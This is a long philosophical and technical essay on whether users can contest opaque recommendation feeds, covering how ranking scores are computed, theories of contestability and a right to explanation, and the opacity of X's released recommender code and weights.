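# Contesting opaque personalisation: whether users can learn how a recommendation acts on them, on what evidence, and to what end

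## What a recommender system does and what it means to contest one

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a larger set. Video apps, music services, online shops and news sites all use one, and on most social media its selections fill the main screen. Personalisation means basing that selection on data about the person, or on guesses drawn from that data. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical study of how feeds affect people's sense of who they are, describes recommenders as engines that determine what users see first and next. *Beyond Personalization* (Neidhardt, 2026) gives rough orders of magnitude for a large platform, where about ten items are chosen for the screen from a billion.

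A newer question is whether a person can challenge such a selection, as an applicant might challenge a refused loan. Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee (2026), in *You Are in Control of Your State*, hold that people have a claim to know which channel a recommendation acts on, on what evidence, and toward what objective. Judging their view requires some knowledge of how the system chooses the next video.

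### One recommendation, from log to feed

A woman who cannot sleep opens a short-video app a little after 1 a.m. and watches several sad videos: a man talking about his divorce, a dog's last day, a slow song over hospital photographs. She doesn't press "like" on any of them or type anything, but the app shows her another sad video.

A recommender starts with a log of data about the user. In its public introduction to its recommender, TikTok lists among the inputs the videos a person has recently watched, finished, liked or skipped, the accounts they follow, their region, and their phone's language and operating system. Most of this is behaviour the person never meant as a message. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out that TikTok's feed starts from such implicit signals, including how long someone watches, whereas older social networks first asked users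 whom they wanted to follow.

A model uses the log to compute an estimate of the person, usually an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers that places people who behave alike close together. Brown describes the reasoning as actuarial: people with some property have engaged with a certain type of content, this woman has the property, so she will probably engage with it too. The property might amount to "sad", to "watches slow videos to the end", or to some mixture that people have no word for. Her inferred state is whatever the system estimates about her at that moment.

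Next, the system selects candidate videos. Running a platform's best models on a billion videos would take too much computing power, so simpler software narrows the selection first. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks about 1,000 videos, and the system then scores the top 200. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* gives a figure of about 100 for successive reels on Instagram, which Meta also owns. A video's retrieval source is the part of the software that put it forward as a candidate.

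For each surviving candidate, further models predict what the woman would do. Would she like it, comment, share it, skip it? Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, adds predictions of how long she would watch, whether she would hide the reel, and whether she would move on to the next one afterwards. The system then combines the predictions into one number. Brown reproduces a simplified version of such a score, which Thorburn, Bengani and Stray drew up to show how platforms do this:

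Value = 1·P(like) + 3·P(comment) + 10·P(share) + 4·(expected dwell time) − 6·P(fake account) − 7·P(low-quality news) − 10·P(clickbait)

P stands for a predicted probability, and dwell time is how long the item stays on the screen. As an invented example, suppose the models give a sad video a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance each of a comment and a share, and an expected dwell time of 0.8 minutes. With no penalties, it scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.10 + 3.2, or 3.43. A cooking video with a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment, a 3% chance of a share and an expected dwell time of 0.3 minutes scores 1.76. The sad video scores almost twice as high, although she is half as likely to give it a like.

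The software sorts the candidates by score and makes final adjustments. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar, for instance because they share a sound, and applies rules about things like the creator's age. When she watches a video to the end, the software logs it and uses the updated log for the next round of recommendations. Neidhardt notes that over time this loop can reinforce even small preferences.

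Personalisation can also work fast. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), researchers ran three test accounts posing as French teenagers on TikTok, letting sad videos play and swiping past everything else. Within 15 to 20 minutes, according to Northeastern Global News, all three feeds consisted almost entirely of videos about mental health, up to half of them with depressive content. The test shows how little input is enough, but three scripted accounts cannot show how often this happens to ordinary users. A larger Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), used viewing histories from nearly 900 American TikTok users. It found that mental health videos were easier to bring into a feed, and harder to get out of it, than videos on many other topics, including cats and politics.

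### What she would ask

The woman first asks about the channel, the route by which a recommendation affects a person: "Am I getting this because the subject interests me, or because I'm low and people who are low keep watching?" A platform could easily reply, "It resembles videos you recently watched," which explains how the system found the video but not whether it works on her interest, mood, attention or habit.

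Her question about evidence would be, "What did I do that led to this, and what did you take it to mean?" Brown shows how much depends on the second half. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may enjoy such videos and want more. It may merely have caught his eye, or he may think it a waste of time, or hate it. He may not have watched at all because his spouse was talking to him. The watch time is the same in every case, and Brown doubts that a glance of this sort counts as a decision. The woman also can't tell whether the time of night affected the recommendation. It appears in neither TikTok's list of signals nor Meta's for Facebook Reels, but both lists are only partial.

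People who aren't told why they see a recommendation can make up their own explanation. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with videos for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives. The real cause in the story is the London neighbourhood she lives in, so any complaint she made would have been about the wrong thing.

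The last question is what objective the recommendation serves, meaning the quantity the system is built or trained to increase. In the invented sum above, expected watch time supplies 3.2 of the sad video's 3.43 points, so the answer would be that the recommendation mostly serves to increase the time the user spends watching.

### What contesting adds

Writers on automated decisions use "contestability" loosely. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it precisely, as the provision of information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". The definition covers one past decision about one layperson who believes that something went wrong. "Revoked" also stands for reviewed, corrected, reconsidered or rerun. Huang and Grote choose "information" over "explanation" because a measure of the model's uncertainty,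 for example, does not explain its output but can help someone argue that the output should not stand.

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the information needed to contest a decision. Under the triggering standard, which they adopt, the information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. An overturn standard would require enough information to reverse the decision. In one of their cases, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. If she learns the cut-off and works out that her true ratio is below it, the bank has good reason to review the refusal. It would reverse the refusal only if it corrected the figure, reran the application and got a different result.

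Suppose the woman with the sad videos fell asleep while her phone looped one of them for forty minutes. The log would show forty minutes of watching. A copy of that entry and her word that she was asleep would plausibly meet the triggering standard. To meet the overturn standard, she would have to show that her feed would have looked different without the entry, and only the company can run that test. A rule that required users to meet the overturn standard at the outset would shut out nearly all of them.

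Information alone does not get a user a review. Huang and Grote say "as a basis" because a challenge also depends on background conditions such as legal safeguards. Full contestability needs both grounds for a challenge and someone who has to deal with it.

Several related ideas get mistaken for contesting a recommender system. One is justification, which in Huang and Grote's scheme concerns whether a model is reliable, fair and legitimate to use on everyone it affects. Developers and the institutions that deploy the model carry the burden of proof. The app's owner might show that its predictions are accurate across millions of users, and the woman could accept that and still maintain that it is wrong about her.

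Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write that recourse takes the decision as valid, while contestability presumes that it may be incorrect. A rejected job applicant gets recourse when the employer tells him that one more internship would have won him an interview. The equivalent for the woman is being told that she will see fewer sad videos if she watches some comedy before midnight. That might work, but it leaves her to fix the recommendations herself.

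An explanation tells a user why something happened. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on the regulation of AI in the public sector, describes explainability as information about a system's logic, core parameters and purposes. It notes that design and policy frameworks treat explainability as a means to contestability. Not every explanation helps a user contest a recommendation. "You are seeing this because people like you watched it" may be true, but it gives her nothing to dispute because it does not say how those people are like her.

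Platforms offer user control, which is related to contestation but distinct from it. TikTok has a "Not interested" option, keyword filters and a button that refreshes the whole feed. On Facebook Video, according to Meta, pressing "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it. The woman can press it at 1:20 a.m. and perhaps see fewer sad videos for a while, without finding out what the system had concluded about her. *CLEAR* (2026), which presents a recommender with an editable list of interests, makes the same criticism that reactions to single items do not reveal what lasting preference the system inferred, or whether a correction held. Meta also lists past presses of "Show less" among the signals used to predict how likely she is to press it again. The system therefore treats her objection as more behavioural data, and nobody has to reply to it.

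### Why a feed is not a loan

The literature on contestability developed around cases such as loans, job applications and exam cheating. Brown suggests that debates about explanation had a similar focus because credit scores and parole predictions are used to allocate benefits and burdens, which makes the threat to fairness plain, whereas recommendations affect people more subtly. Recommendation feeds lack many of the features that writers on loan decisions take for granted.

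The obvious difference is volume. *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, collected the TikTok histories of 100 paid volunteers who used the app regularly and found that each saw an average of 332 videos a day. Because of how the sample was chosen, the figure does not describe everyone with an account. At that rate, a person receives about 10,000 decisions a month, too many to appeal one by one.

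Huang and Grote's account also starts from an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan, but the woman is only shown a video. The app passed over perhaps hundreds of others to show it, but she cannot see them and would not think of them as withheld from her. A bank can later grant a loan it refused, but once she has watched the video, there is little left to reverse.

The most awkward difference is in what counts as a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct when it matches a fact that the decision maker could not observe directly, such as whether the applicant would repay or whether the student cheated. A bank that turns away someone who would have repaid has failed by its own standard, and the applicant can contest the decision on that basis. A feed mostly predicts the user's own behaviour. The model predicted that the woman would keep watching, and she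 did, so the recommendation succeeded by that standard. Her complaint is that the standard is a bad one. Freiesleben and colleagues set such disputes aside to concentrate on errors in what decision makers believe, so many complaints about feeds fall largely outside their framework.

A useful challenge to a feed would target something that lasts longer than one recommendation. A single video is trivial, and anyone can swipe past it. The case for contesting a month of videos is much stronger, particularly if swiping does not work. One TikTok user in The Philadelphia Inquirer's article had tried scrolling past mental health videos without engaging, and they kept coming.

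### What a challenge could aim at

An inference about a user is the closest equivalent in a feed to Aisha's wrong ratio. "Wants videos about depression" can be false, and it can influence thousands of later choices until it is corrected. For errors in a bank's records, Huang and Grote favour showing people what is on file and asking whether it is right over any clever explanation. *CLEAR* attempts something similar for recommendations. It states interests in ordinary language, checks which of the user's own actions support each inferred interest, and gives the user's additions and deletions precedence over later inferences. But it does not claim to display everything the system holds about the user, and most recommenders keep their estimates as unlabelled numbers, which are much harder to show people.

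She could also challenge a pattern. TikTok users can request their viewing history, with the time and watch length of each video, so she could work out what share of the videos she watched after midnight were sad and whether that share fell once she began pressing "Not interested". A rise would be a fair reason to investigate, but it would seldom be conclusive, because the company can reply that she went on watching. The remedy would be a changed mix of videos from then on rather than a reversal, perhaps with a limit on how much of one theme the feed can show at night.

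The rule underlies both. It might, for example, put weight on dwell time or leave out what she will think of her viewing in the morning. A complaint about the rule applies to every user, so Huang and Grote would treat it as a matter of justification, which they separate from contestability because the two tasks may require very different information. Alfrink and colleagues, whose broader definition they reject, would include many such complaints under contestability, and *Two Means to an End Goal* likewise includes audits and challenges by third parties. The broader usage suits feeds better, since a user whose only grievance is the weight on her watching time would otherwise have nothing to contest. Huang and Grote are still right about the information. The woman sees one feed, and her case might be enough to make someone examine the rule, but showing that the rule is wrong would take the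 records of a great many other people, which she has no way to get.

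## The argument that users have a claim to know

In *You Are in Control of Your State* (May 2026), Biswas and colleagues mainly want to explain why the same person reacts differently to the same event on different days. Little of the paper concerns feeds, and their remark about what users have a claim to know comes in a short ethical passage near the end, without a step-by-step argument. Someone has to supply that argument before the woman with the sad videos can rely on the remark.

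### A person as a changing set of weights

In one of their examples, a student gets the same comment from an examiner on two essays, a week apart. The first time, she rewrites for two hours and hands in a stronger draft. The second time, she closes the document and doesn't go back to it for three days. Biswas and colleagues put the difference down to her state, by which they mean a set of hidden weights that governs how she takes in the next event. In symbols, the state Sₜ at time t, together with the event Xₜ and her earlier history Hₜ₋₁, settles how likely each possible decision Aₜ and outcome Yₜ is:

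P(Aₜ, Yₜ | Sₜ, Xₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

Suppose a sad video scores 0.3 for how well it fits the woman's interests and 0.9 for how well it fits a low mood. On a weekday afternoon, interest might have a weight of 0.8 and mood 0.2, so the video's pull on her is 0.24 + 0.18, or 0.42. At 1 a.m. the weights might swap, and the pull becomes 0.06 + 0.72, or 0.78. A profile of her tastes would look the same at both times. The paper makes this criticism of a common approach in machine learning, which treats the person as constant and the context as variable.

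Sleep and hormonal cycles shift the weights slowly, while work, meals, company and media shift them over minutes or hours. A sudden noise can shift them in seconds. Because media shift the weights, a feed on this view changes the state its software is estimating. The paper gives no equation for how the weights change. It offers a framework and six requirements for any system that claims to work with a person's state. The last column below lists the measures it proposes for checking each requirement, most of which it only names.

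| Requirement | What the system has to do | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Real-time state estimation | Keep an estimate for each individual and update it closer to hourly than daily | Accuracy of predictions within a day |
| C2. Causal-path attribution | Identify the channel behind an unexpected outcome | Recovery of the effects of particular interventions |
| C3. Intervention timing | Act when the person's state is shifting, not when engagement triggers it | Size of effect at different times |
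| C4. Outcome forecasting | Give probabilities for this individual under a given intervention | Hit rate for the individual over time |
| C5. Counterfactual replay | Reconstruct what would have happened in a past episode under a different intervention | An "auditability score" |
| C6. Welfare separation | Keep signals of engagement apart from signals of long-term welfare | An index of how far the two come apart |

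A system that met C2 and C6 would contain answers to questions about its channel and its objective. C5 would let the company rerun the night the woman fell asleep with a video looping and check whether her feed would have come out differently. But none of the six requires the system to record which observations an estimate is based on, or requires anyone to tell the user anything, so a company could meet all six without disclosing any results.

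In section 8.7 of their paper, Biswas and colleagues warn that a system able to find the moments when a person is most open to change could serve her welfare or extract more engagement from her. They therefore call C6 an ethical requirement as well as an engineering one. They add that users have an interest in the "structural identifiability" of systems that model them, which means roughly that someone could work out a model's inner structure from its inputs and outputs. They argue that people whose state a system infers have a "meaningful claim" to know the channel, the evidence and the objective, and they call the opacity of present systems "a barrier to contestation".

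As an argument, the passage comes to this:

1. The system infers a person's state.
2. It can pick the moments when the person is easiest to influence.
3. Anyone whom it influences in this way has an interest in being able to object.
4. Objecting requires answers about the channel, the evidence and the objective.
5. So the person has a claim to those answers.

A claim is most naturally understood as weaker than a right. If users have a claim to know, the company must answer them unless it has a stronger reason not to, whereas a right would require it to answer in nearly every case. Much of the philosophical dispute is about rights.

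### Inference and timing

Every recommender estimates something about its users, but the premise about inference concerns a particular kind of estimate, which Biswas and colleagues say most current software does not make. The systems they call "correlational" update their profiles every session or week and act on engagement. These systems cannot distinguish a moment of openness from any other moment of heavy use. Taken strictly, the premises about inference and timing describe systems that Biswas and colleagues would like to see built, while their complaint about opacity concerns the systems people already use.

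A looser reading, in which any estimate made in the moment counts, avoids this problem. The embedding that a video app updates during a session would then qualify. The feeds in Amnesty International's test changed within 20 minutes, much faster than they would with a weekly profile.

Evidence that companies can spot weak moments comes from outside the paper. Brown describes how Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing on online manipulation, discuss a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the document, the company could tell in real time from young people's posts, pictures and online activity when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". It could then have aimed advertisements at them. The document shows what Facebook believed it could do, or wanted others to believe. It concerns advertising and does not establish that the method worked or that any feed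 uses it.

Biswas and colleagues report their own observations from a behavioural support platform in India. More than 200,000 people, about 70% of them students, consented to the use of their de-identified data, and the paper draws on 24 months of activity logs and self-reports. They say that prompts that arrived near a user's usual moments of transition tended to have a strong effect, and that badly timed prompts had little or none. They report no effect sizes, and their charts on timing are illustrations, not plots of data. Because the study was observational, the pattern might mean only that people respond to prompts when they have time to. They propose a trial that varies timing and content independently, which would settle the matter, but they have yet to report any results.

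Their platform also differs from a feed because its software controls when prompts are sent. The woman opened the video app herself at 1 a.m., so the app selected what she saw but not when she saw it, except on nights when a notification brings her back. If people in low moods watch sad videos for longest, a model trained to predict watch time will tend to show them sad videos, even if no engineer intended this and nobody labelled the pattern "low mood". For feeds, the premise about timing should therefore be that the system can make use of a moment when she is easy to influence. That is plausible, though she cannot find out whether it happened to her.

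### An interest in objecting

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from Kafka's Josef K., who is executed without ever learning the charge against him. Her modern example is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C. After the city fired some of Bax's colleagues on the basis of a scoring model, Bax asked how it could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Vredenburgh says such people lack informed self-advocacy, her term for being able to put one's interests and values to decision-makers, plan around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes.

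She thinks this interest is weighty in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid. Private companies can qualify if they distribute goods that matter to justice or unavoidably exercise coercive or manipulative power. A video app does not distribute goods such as mortgages, so the case for including it rests mainly on manipulation. Brown notes that Vredenburgh does not discuss recommendations on social media. In Brown's summary, Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities and steers them toward the manipulator's ends. They think it stops people from forming decisions that they can endorse as their own. On this account, the woman could have a complaint even if the sad videos did her no measurable harm.

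It is less clear whether she can avoid the app. Brown cites an experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Seventy-eight percent of participants set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who set such limits evidently find it hard to stop unaided, but the limits worked, so the apps could be escaped. A feed is harder to avoid than a magazine but easier to avoid than a welfare office, which a claimant has to deal with.

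Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI and power, argues that people must be able to know about governing power and, if need be, challenge it, according to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a notice from his research group, MINT Lab. Whoever decides what billions of people see next arguably governs their attention. Lazar's requirement suits the rule behind a feed better than any one recommendation, and a company could meet much of it by publishing the same account to everyone. In *The Right to Contest AI*, the lawyers Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to the system-wide regulation that American proposals favour. Their examples are university admissions, loans and vaccine distribution, where the stakes are clear.

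One objection is that a single recommended video has too little at stake to require an explanation. Vredenburgh would accept this, since the right to explanation she defends does not apply in such cases. The objection holds for individual recommendations and for a great many patterns of recommendations. A music app that suggests dull songs for a year, for example, has wronged nobody. But the objection fails for patterns that bear on someone's health, money or mood, such as months of depressive videos late at night. A company could explain the inferences and rules behind such a pattern once and update the explanation when they change. This reply narrows the conclusion. The paper's phrase "a user whose state is being inferred" covers nearly everyone with an account, but the argument supports a claim to know only for users to whom the pattern matters.

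A newspaper editor may put a sad story on the front page because it sells, and owes readers no explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues more generally that the case for explaining automated decisions demands a level of scrutiny that nobody ever applied to actuaries or bank managers. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, likewise hold that defenders of the right unjustifiably ask more of certain automated decisions than of comparable policies.

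The reply is that users' claim rests on the inferences made about them, not on automation. The editor chooses one page for everybody without knowing which reader is awake and miserable. Other people see that page and can criticise it in public, whereas only the woman sees her feed. A salesman who notes which evenings a customer sounds low, and rings her on those evenings, owes her an account even though he uses no algorithm. Vredenburgh's argument doesn't depend on automation either, since it covers any opaque bureaucracy. The comparison with editors does hold for software that makes no inference about anyone, such as a list of the day's most popular videos that is identical for every user, and users have no claim of this kind against it.

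### Whether objecting takes all three answers

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to question whether users need only evidence that something went wrong, which would be easier to provide than an explanation. Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint without any explanation from the employers. Vredenburgh then considers applicants in Behm's position whose fathers are not lawyers. Most would not have seen that the score was grounds for a complaint, because they would not have known what the employers took it to measure or why that might be wrong.

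Like the other Kyles, the woman would not learn from a bare record of her watching that she had grounds for a complaint. Taylor gives an example closer to her case, in which someone asks why YouTube picked a conspiracy video to play next. One true answer is that it resembles videos the person has watched. A more detailed answer, also true in Taylor's imagined case, is that people who watch conspiracy videos are more likely than others to binge. Only the detailed answer gives the viewer something to object to, because the short one sounds harmless.

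The definition of manipulation gives a further reason for asking these questions in particular. Picking the right moment is often kind. A friend waits until someone has slept before raising a difficult subject, and a good support app might do the same. To tell considerate timing from manipulation, one has to know whether the influence works through a weakness, what the influencer knew of that weakness, and whose ends it served. Those are close to the questions about channel, evidence and objective. Without the answers, the woman cannot tell whether she has a grievance.

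Still, "requires" is too strong, because the pattern in her viewing history could support a complaint on its own. She needs the answers to make some objections, chiefly that the system has misjudged her or is exploiting her.

Taylor doubts that anyone could supply such explanations. Complex models may not yield a reliable account of which factors made the difference. Taylor also thinks that people who want a system's reasons for a decision are asking the wrong sort of thing, as if they asked a cloud why it had rained on them. This objection does not apply equally to the three questions. People at the company chose the objective, and they had reasons for it. Taylor allows that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but replies that owners usually keep those secret. Companies could change that policy, though, and Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask a more open company for its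 reasons. Part of the evidence is on record. The channel is much harder to explain, because it concerns cause and effect inside a person, and the company may not know it. In that case "we don't know" is the honest answer, and it is useful because a company that cannot tell whether its feed works through low mood cannot credibly assure the user that it doesn't.

### From an interest to a claim

Vredenburgh adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of when an interest obliges others to protect it. A serious interest is not enough on its own, because it must also be widespread and under threat. The proposed protection must serve the interest better than the alternatives would, and its burden must be tolerable for everyone concerned, including those who have to provide it.

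Critics of a right to explanation mostly think there are better alternatives. Taylor would judge automated systems by their outcomes. On this view, if a system spreads falsehoods or entrenches poverty, we have reason enough to act without reconstructing its reasoning. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that for the most popular versions of the right, an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision about an individual was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

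They are probably right about many harms. A study of thousands of feeds would reveal more about depressive content than any number of personal explanations. But it could show that a feed is harmless on average and still leave the woman with a false label. Huang and Grote object that proposals of this kind leave out the individual's agency. Karlan and Kugelberg also make an exception for situations like hers, which may be less rare on feeds than elsewhere because the software constantly makes new guesses about every user. Nor does their conclusion rule out a claim in the weaker sense, since there can be good reason to tell a particular person what a company has inferred about her moods even if there is no general right to explanation.

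Pamuk warns in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations can increase the power of whoever gives them. Pamuk is concerned with counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result. In one of the paper's scenarios, parents learn from a child protection algorithm that they must move house or seek treatment to keep their child. This helps the parents reach their goal, but it also gives the state power over how they live. Advice to watch comedy before midnight would have a similar effect on a tiny scale. But the woman wants answers that describe what the system did without telling her how to behave. Pamuk writes about governments and wants them to justify whole systems to the public in terms it can understand. An answer about the system's objective comes close to this because it is the same for every user.

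The three questions differ in how much they would cost to answer. Vredenburgh does not think that institutions owe each person a tailored explanation, which she regards as intolerably expensive. She asks for a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free experts to help people use it. Users could learn a recommender's objective from such a description, but it may not cover the evidence behind their own recommendations, which is personal. However, part of the expense she has in mind is collecting detailed data about individuals, which a video platform has already done for its own purposes. Adding the system's inferences to the viewing history that TikTok users can already request would cost something, but much less than starting from nothing.

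Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, identify another drawback of requiring full explanations. Explanations that help people stand up for themselves must be true and open to checking. They argue that these demands conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover their criteria as they go along, so requiring full explanations would make those decisions worse. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness and trust sometimes can. Recommenders fit their description in part, since the software learns for itself which patterns predict watching. The objective fits it less well, because people set it in advance. The loss of accuracy also seems easier to bear here than in medicine, since the feed might become only a little worse at predicting what would keep the woman watching, and she disputes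 whether that was worth predicting.

These arguments might apply to states but not to companies. Citizens cannot opt out of the state, and it acts in their name, whereas an app is private property that people use by choice. Lazar's argument is about governing power, and a critic can reject the extra step needed to apply it to a platform. Vredenburgh's argument covers private institutions but gives people a weaker claim against them. People have an interest in having their interests considered, but generally no claim to an equal say in the rules. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, address businesses directly and base the right on trust and informed consent, without an analogy to government. Their approach suits the woman's case because she may have agreed at signup to let the app use her viewing data, but could hardly have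 consented to an estimate of her mood that nobody mentioned. If the company relies on her consent, it has reason to tell her later what that consent turned out to cover.

A claim on these grounds entitles a user only to information, not to a vote on how the company ranks videos. The claim is strongest for the objective, because the company knows it and can state it in a sentence or two without publishing code. It is nearly as strong for the evidence when the pattern affects something serious. She is also entitled to be told what the company knows and doesn't know about the channel through which a recommendation acts on her.

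### What counts against the paper and what only against its authors

Biswas and colleagues say that theirs is a position paper and that its observations are qualitative. Their lack of measurements weakens the premise about timing but not the moral premises. The timing premise is weakened only in part, because if nobody outside a company knows whether its software exploits users' weak moments, that is itself a reason for users to ask.

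Biswas and Gupta co-founded the business that runs the platform and hold shares in it, and Mukherjee is an AI researcher at Dots-In, which the paper lists among its authors' affiliations. They stand to gain if readers believe software that takes account of people's states works better than ordinary software. This is a reason to wait for independent evidence on how well such software works, but it doesn't affect whether users have a claim to know. That claim would bind their own platform as well as its rivals.

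More embarrassingly, the authors call architectural opacity a barrier to contestation but decline to describe the architecture by which their own platform decides what to show and when, because it is the subject of patent applications. This apparent hypocrisy does not refute their argument, but it does expose an ambiguity in it. If users need to know the architecture in order to object, the authors' platform is a barrier too. If users need to know only how a recommendation acts on them, on what evidence, and to what end, a company can tell them while keeping its architecture confidential, and the paper is wrong to blame architectural opacity. The second reading is better, because a user can dispute "we took you to be low" without seeing any code.

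The most damaging point is the authors' own view that people are poor judges of what causes their behaviour. They write that conscious thought handles perhaps 40 to 60 bits a second, against some 10¹¹ neural events, and that what reaches consciousness depends on the person's state. (Bits and nerve firings are different units, so the ratio means little, but the claim about introspection rests on separate research.) They also think that when someone in a bad state reasons about a decision, the reasoning mostly restates what that state already favours. If the woman tells the company, "I wasn't low, I just liked the song," her word is, on this view, weak evidence against the log.

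This weakens the argument itself, because a claim to grounds for objecting is of little use to someone whose objections carry no weight. But it does not affect all of her objections. She needs no insight into her own motives to report that she was asleep while the video looped, which is a fact about her circumstances, or to say that she does not want her bad nights used to keep her watching. The second objection states what she values, and Vredenburgh points out that people are often the best judges of their own interests and values. The log is also unreliable, as Brown's example of the twelve-second stop shows. Biswas and colleagues rely on self-reports themselves. Their platform collects users' reports of mood, and they plan to check its estimates against short forms of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, questionnaires that ask people how they have been feeling.

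She loses authority over the channel through which the recommendation acted on her. If the company says that low mood kept her watching and she says that it was the music, neither her word nor her viewing time can settle which is right. She may still know enough to meet Huang and Grote's triggering standard and get a review started. And if the authors are right that a bad state affects a person's reasoning, she should be able to make her case the next day, with the record in front of her, as well as by pressing a button at 1:20 in the morning.

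## Why present recommender systems are hard to see into

Suppose the woman takes her questions and her viewing history to the company. The company might know the answers and withhold them, or give her a file that only an engineer could read. Or its engineers might search the system and find nothing that matches her questions. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished these three kinds of opacity, which come from secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and form of learned models. Each needs a different remedy. The company can publish what it keeps secret, and an expert can read the file for her, but neither helps if the model holds no answer in a form that anyone can read.

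### How a learned model gets hard to read

Many recommenders match a user to an item by multiplying their embeddings position by position and adding up the products. With two-number embeddings, a user at (1, 0) and a video at (0.6, 0.8) have a match of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If every embedding in the system is rotated by a quarter turn, the user becomes (0, 1), the video becomes (−0.8, 0.6), and the match is still 0.6. Every other match also stays the same, so the system behaves exactly as before, even though the user's first number has changed from 1 to 0. That number therefore has no meaning by itself. Such a model lacks the structural identifiability that Biswas and colleagues ask for, because its behaviour doesn't uniquely determine its numbers. The rotation does preserve which users lie close together and which videos lie in their direction.

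Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, and they are one part of a much larger system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces one post through the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in September 2025. The post is a reply by someone the viewer doesn't follow, and it competes with some 1,700 candidates. The software that searches beyond the accounts a viewer follows merges about 35 retrieval sources. A model then predicts 15 reactions to the reply, and the weighted sum of these predictions is its score. Rules multiply the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 0.5625 of the original. Readers of the code can check this arithmetic but not the predictions, because the release doesn't include the model that makes them.

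Experiments also make recommendations harder to explain, because X can change its settings while the system runs and give different groups of users different values. One option in the 2025 code, off by default, adds random noise to the ranking weights, redrawn daily for each user. Two people with identical histories can therefore get different feeds, and a correct explanation may become wrong within days.

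Until recently, engineers supplied many of a model's inputs by hand as named "features", such as a post's predicted topic or whether its author had a verified account. In the May 2026 guide to its rewritten system, X (2026) states that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature". Its new ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from Grok-1, a language model by the AI company xAI. Phoenix takes the sequence of a user's past actions and a candidate post, and estimates the probability of each of 15 reactions. If a system with a topic feature filed the video of the dog's last day under "pets" or "grief", someone could check which, but Phoenix need not contain a topic label at all.

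Generative recommenders take the same idea further by producing the identifier of the next item in a user's sequence of actions, much as a language model produces the next word. Finding candidates and ranking them can then become a single step, though Phoenix still does them separately. Meta is heading in a similar direction. Bekavac and Mayer report that Mark Zuckerberg told investors the company was merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

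The new design is worse for outsiders in some ways, but an auditor with access to the model could check individual scores. Phoenix scores each candidate post independently of the others in the batch, so rerunning a single post should give the same score. But the auditor still wouldn't know the reason for the score. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Engadget that decisions were moving beyond the understanding of even the engineers who work on these systems.

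### What X released in 2026

X published the code for its rewritten recommender system on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reported that X withheld its ranking weights "for security reasons", although it had published them in 2023. X also gave no information about the training data. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, described the January code as readable but not runnable, because it came without a trained model.

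The next large update arrived on 15 May, nearly four months later. It included a small trained version of Phoenix that people could run on their own computers, with embeddings of 256 numbers. The rest was less usable. Roberg's *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* reports that the server code referred to more than sixty named settings, including the weights for likes and reports, in a module that X had left out.

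On 13 August X finally published the weights it uses in production, along with the code that trains and runs Phoenix and the rules that limit a post's visibility. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (the title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), gives the main values:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
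| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply, quotation or private message | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

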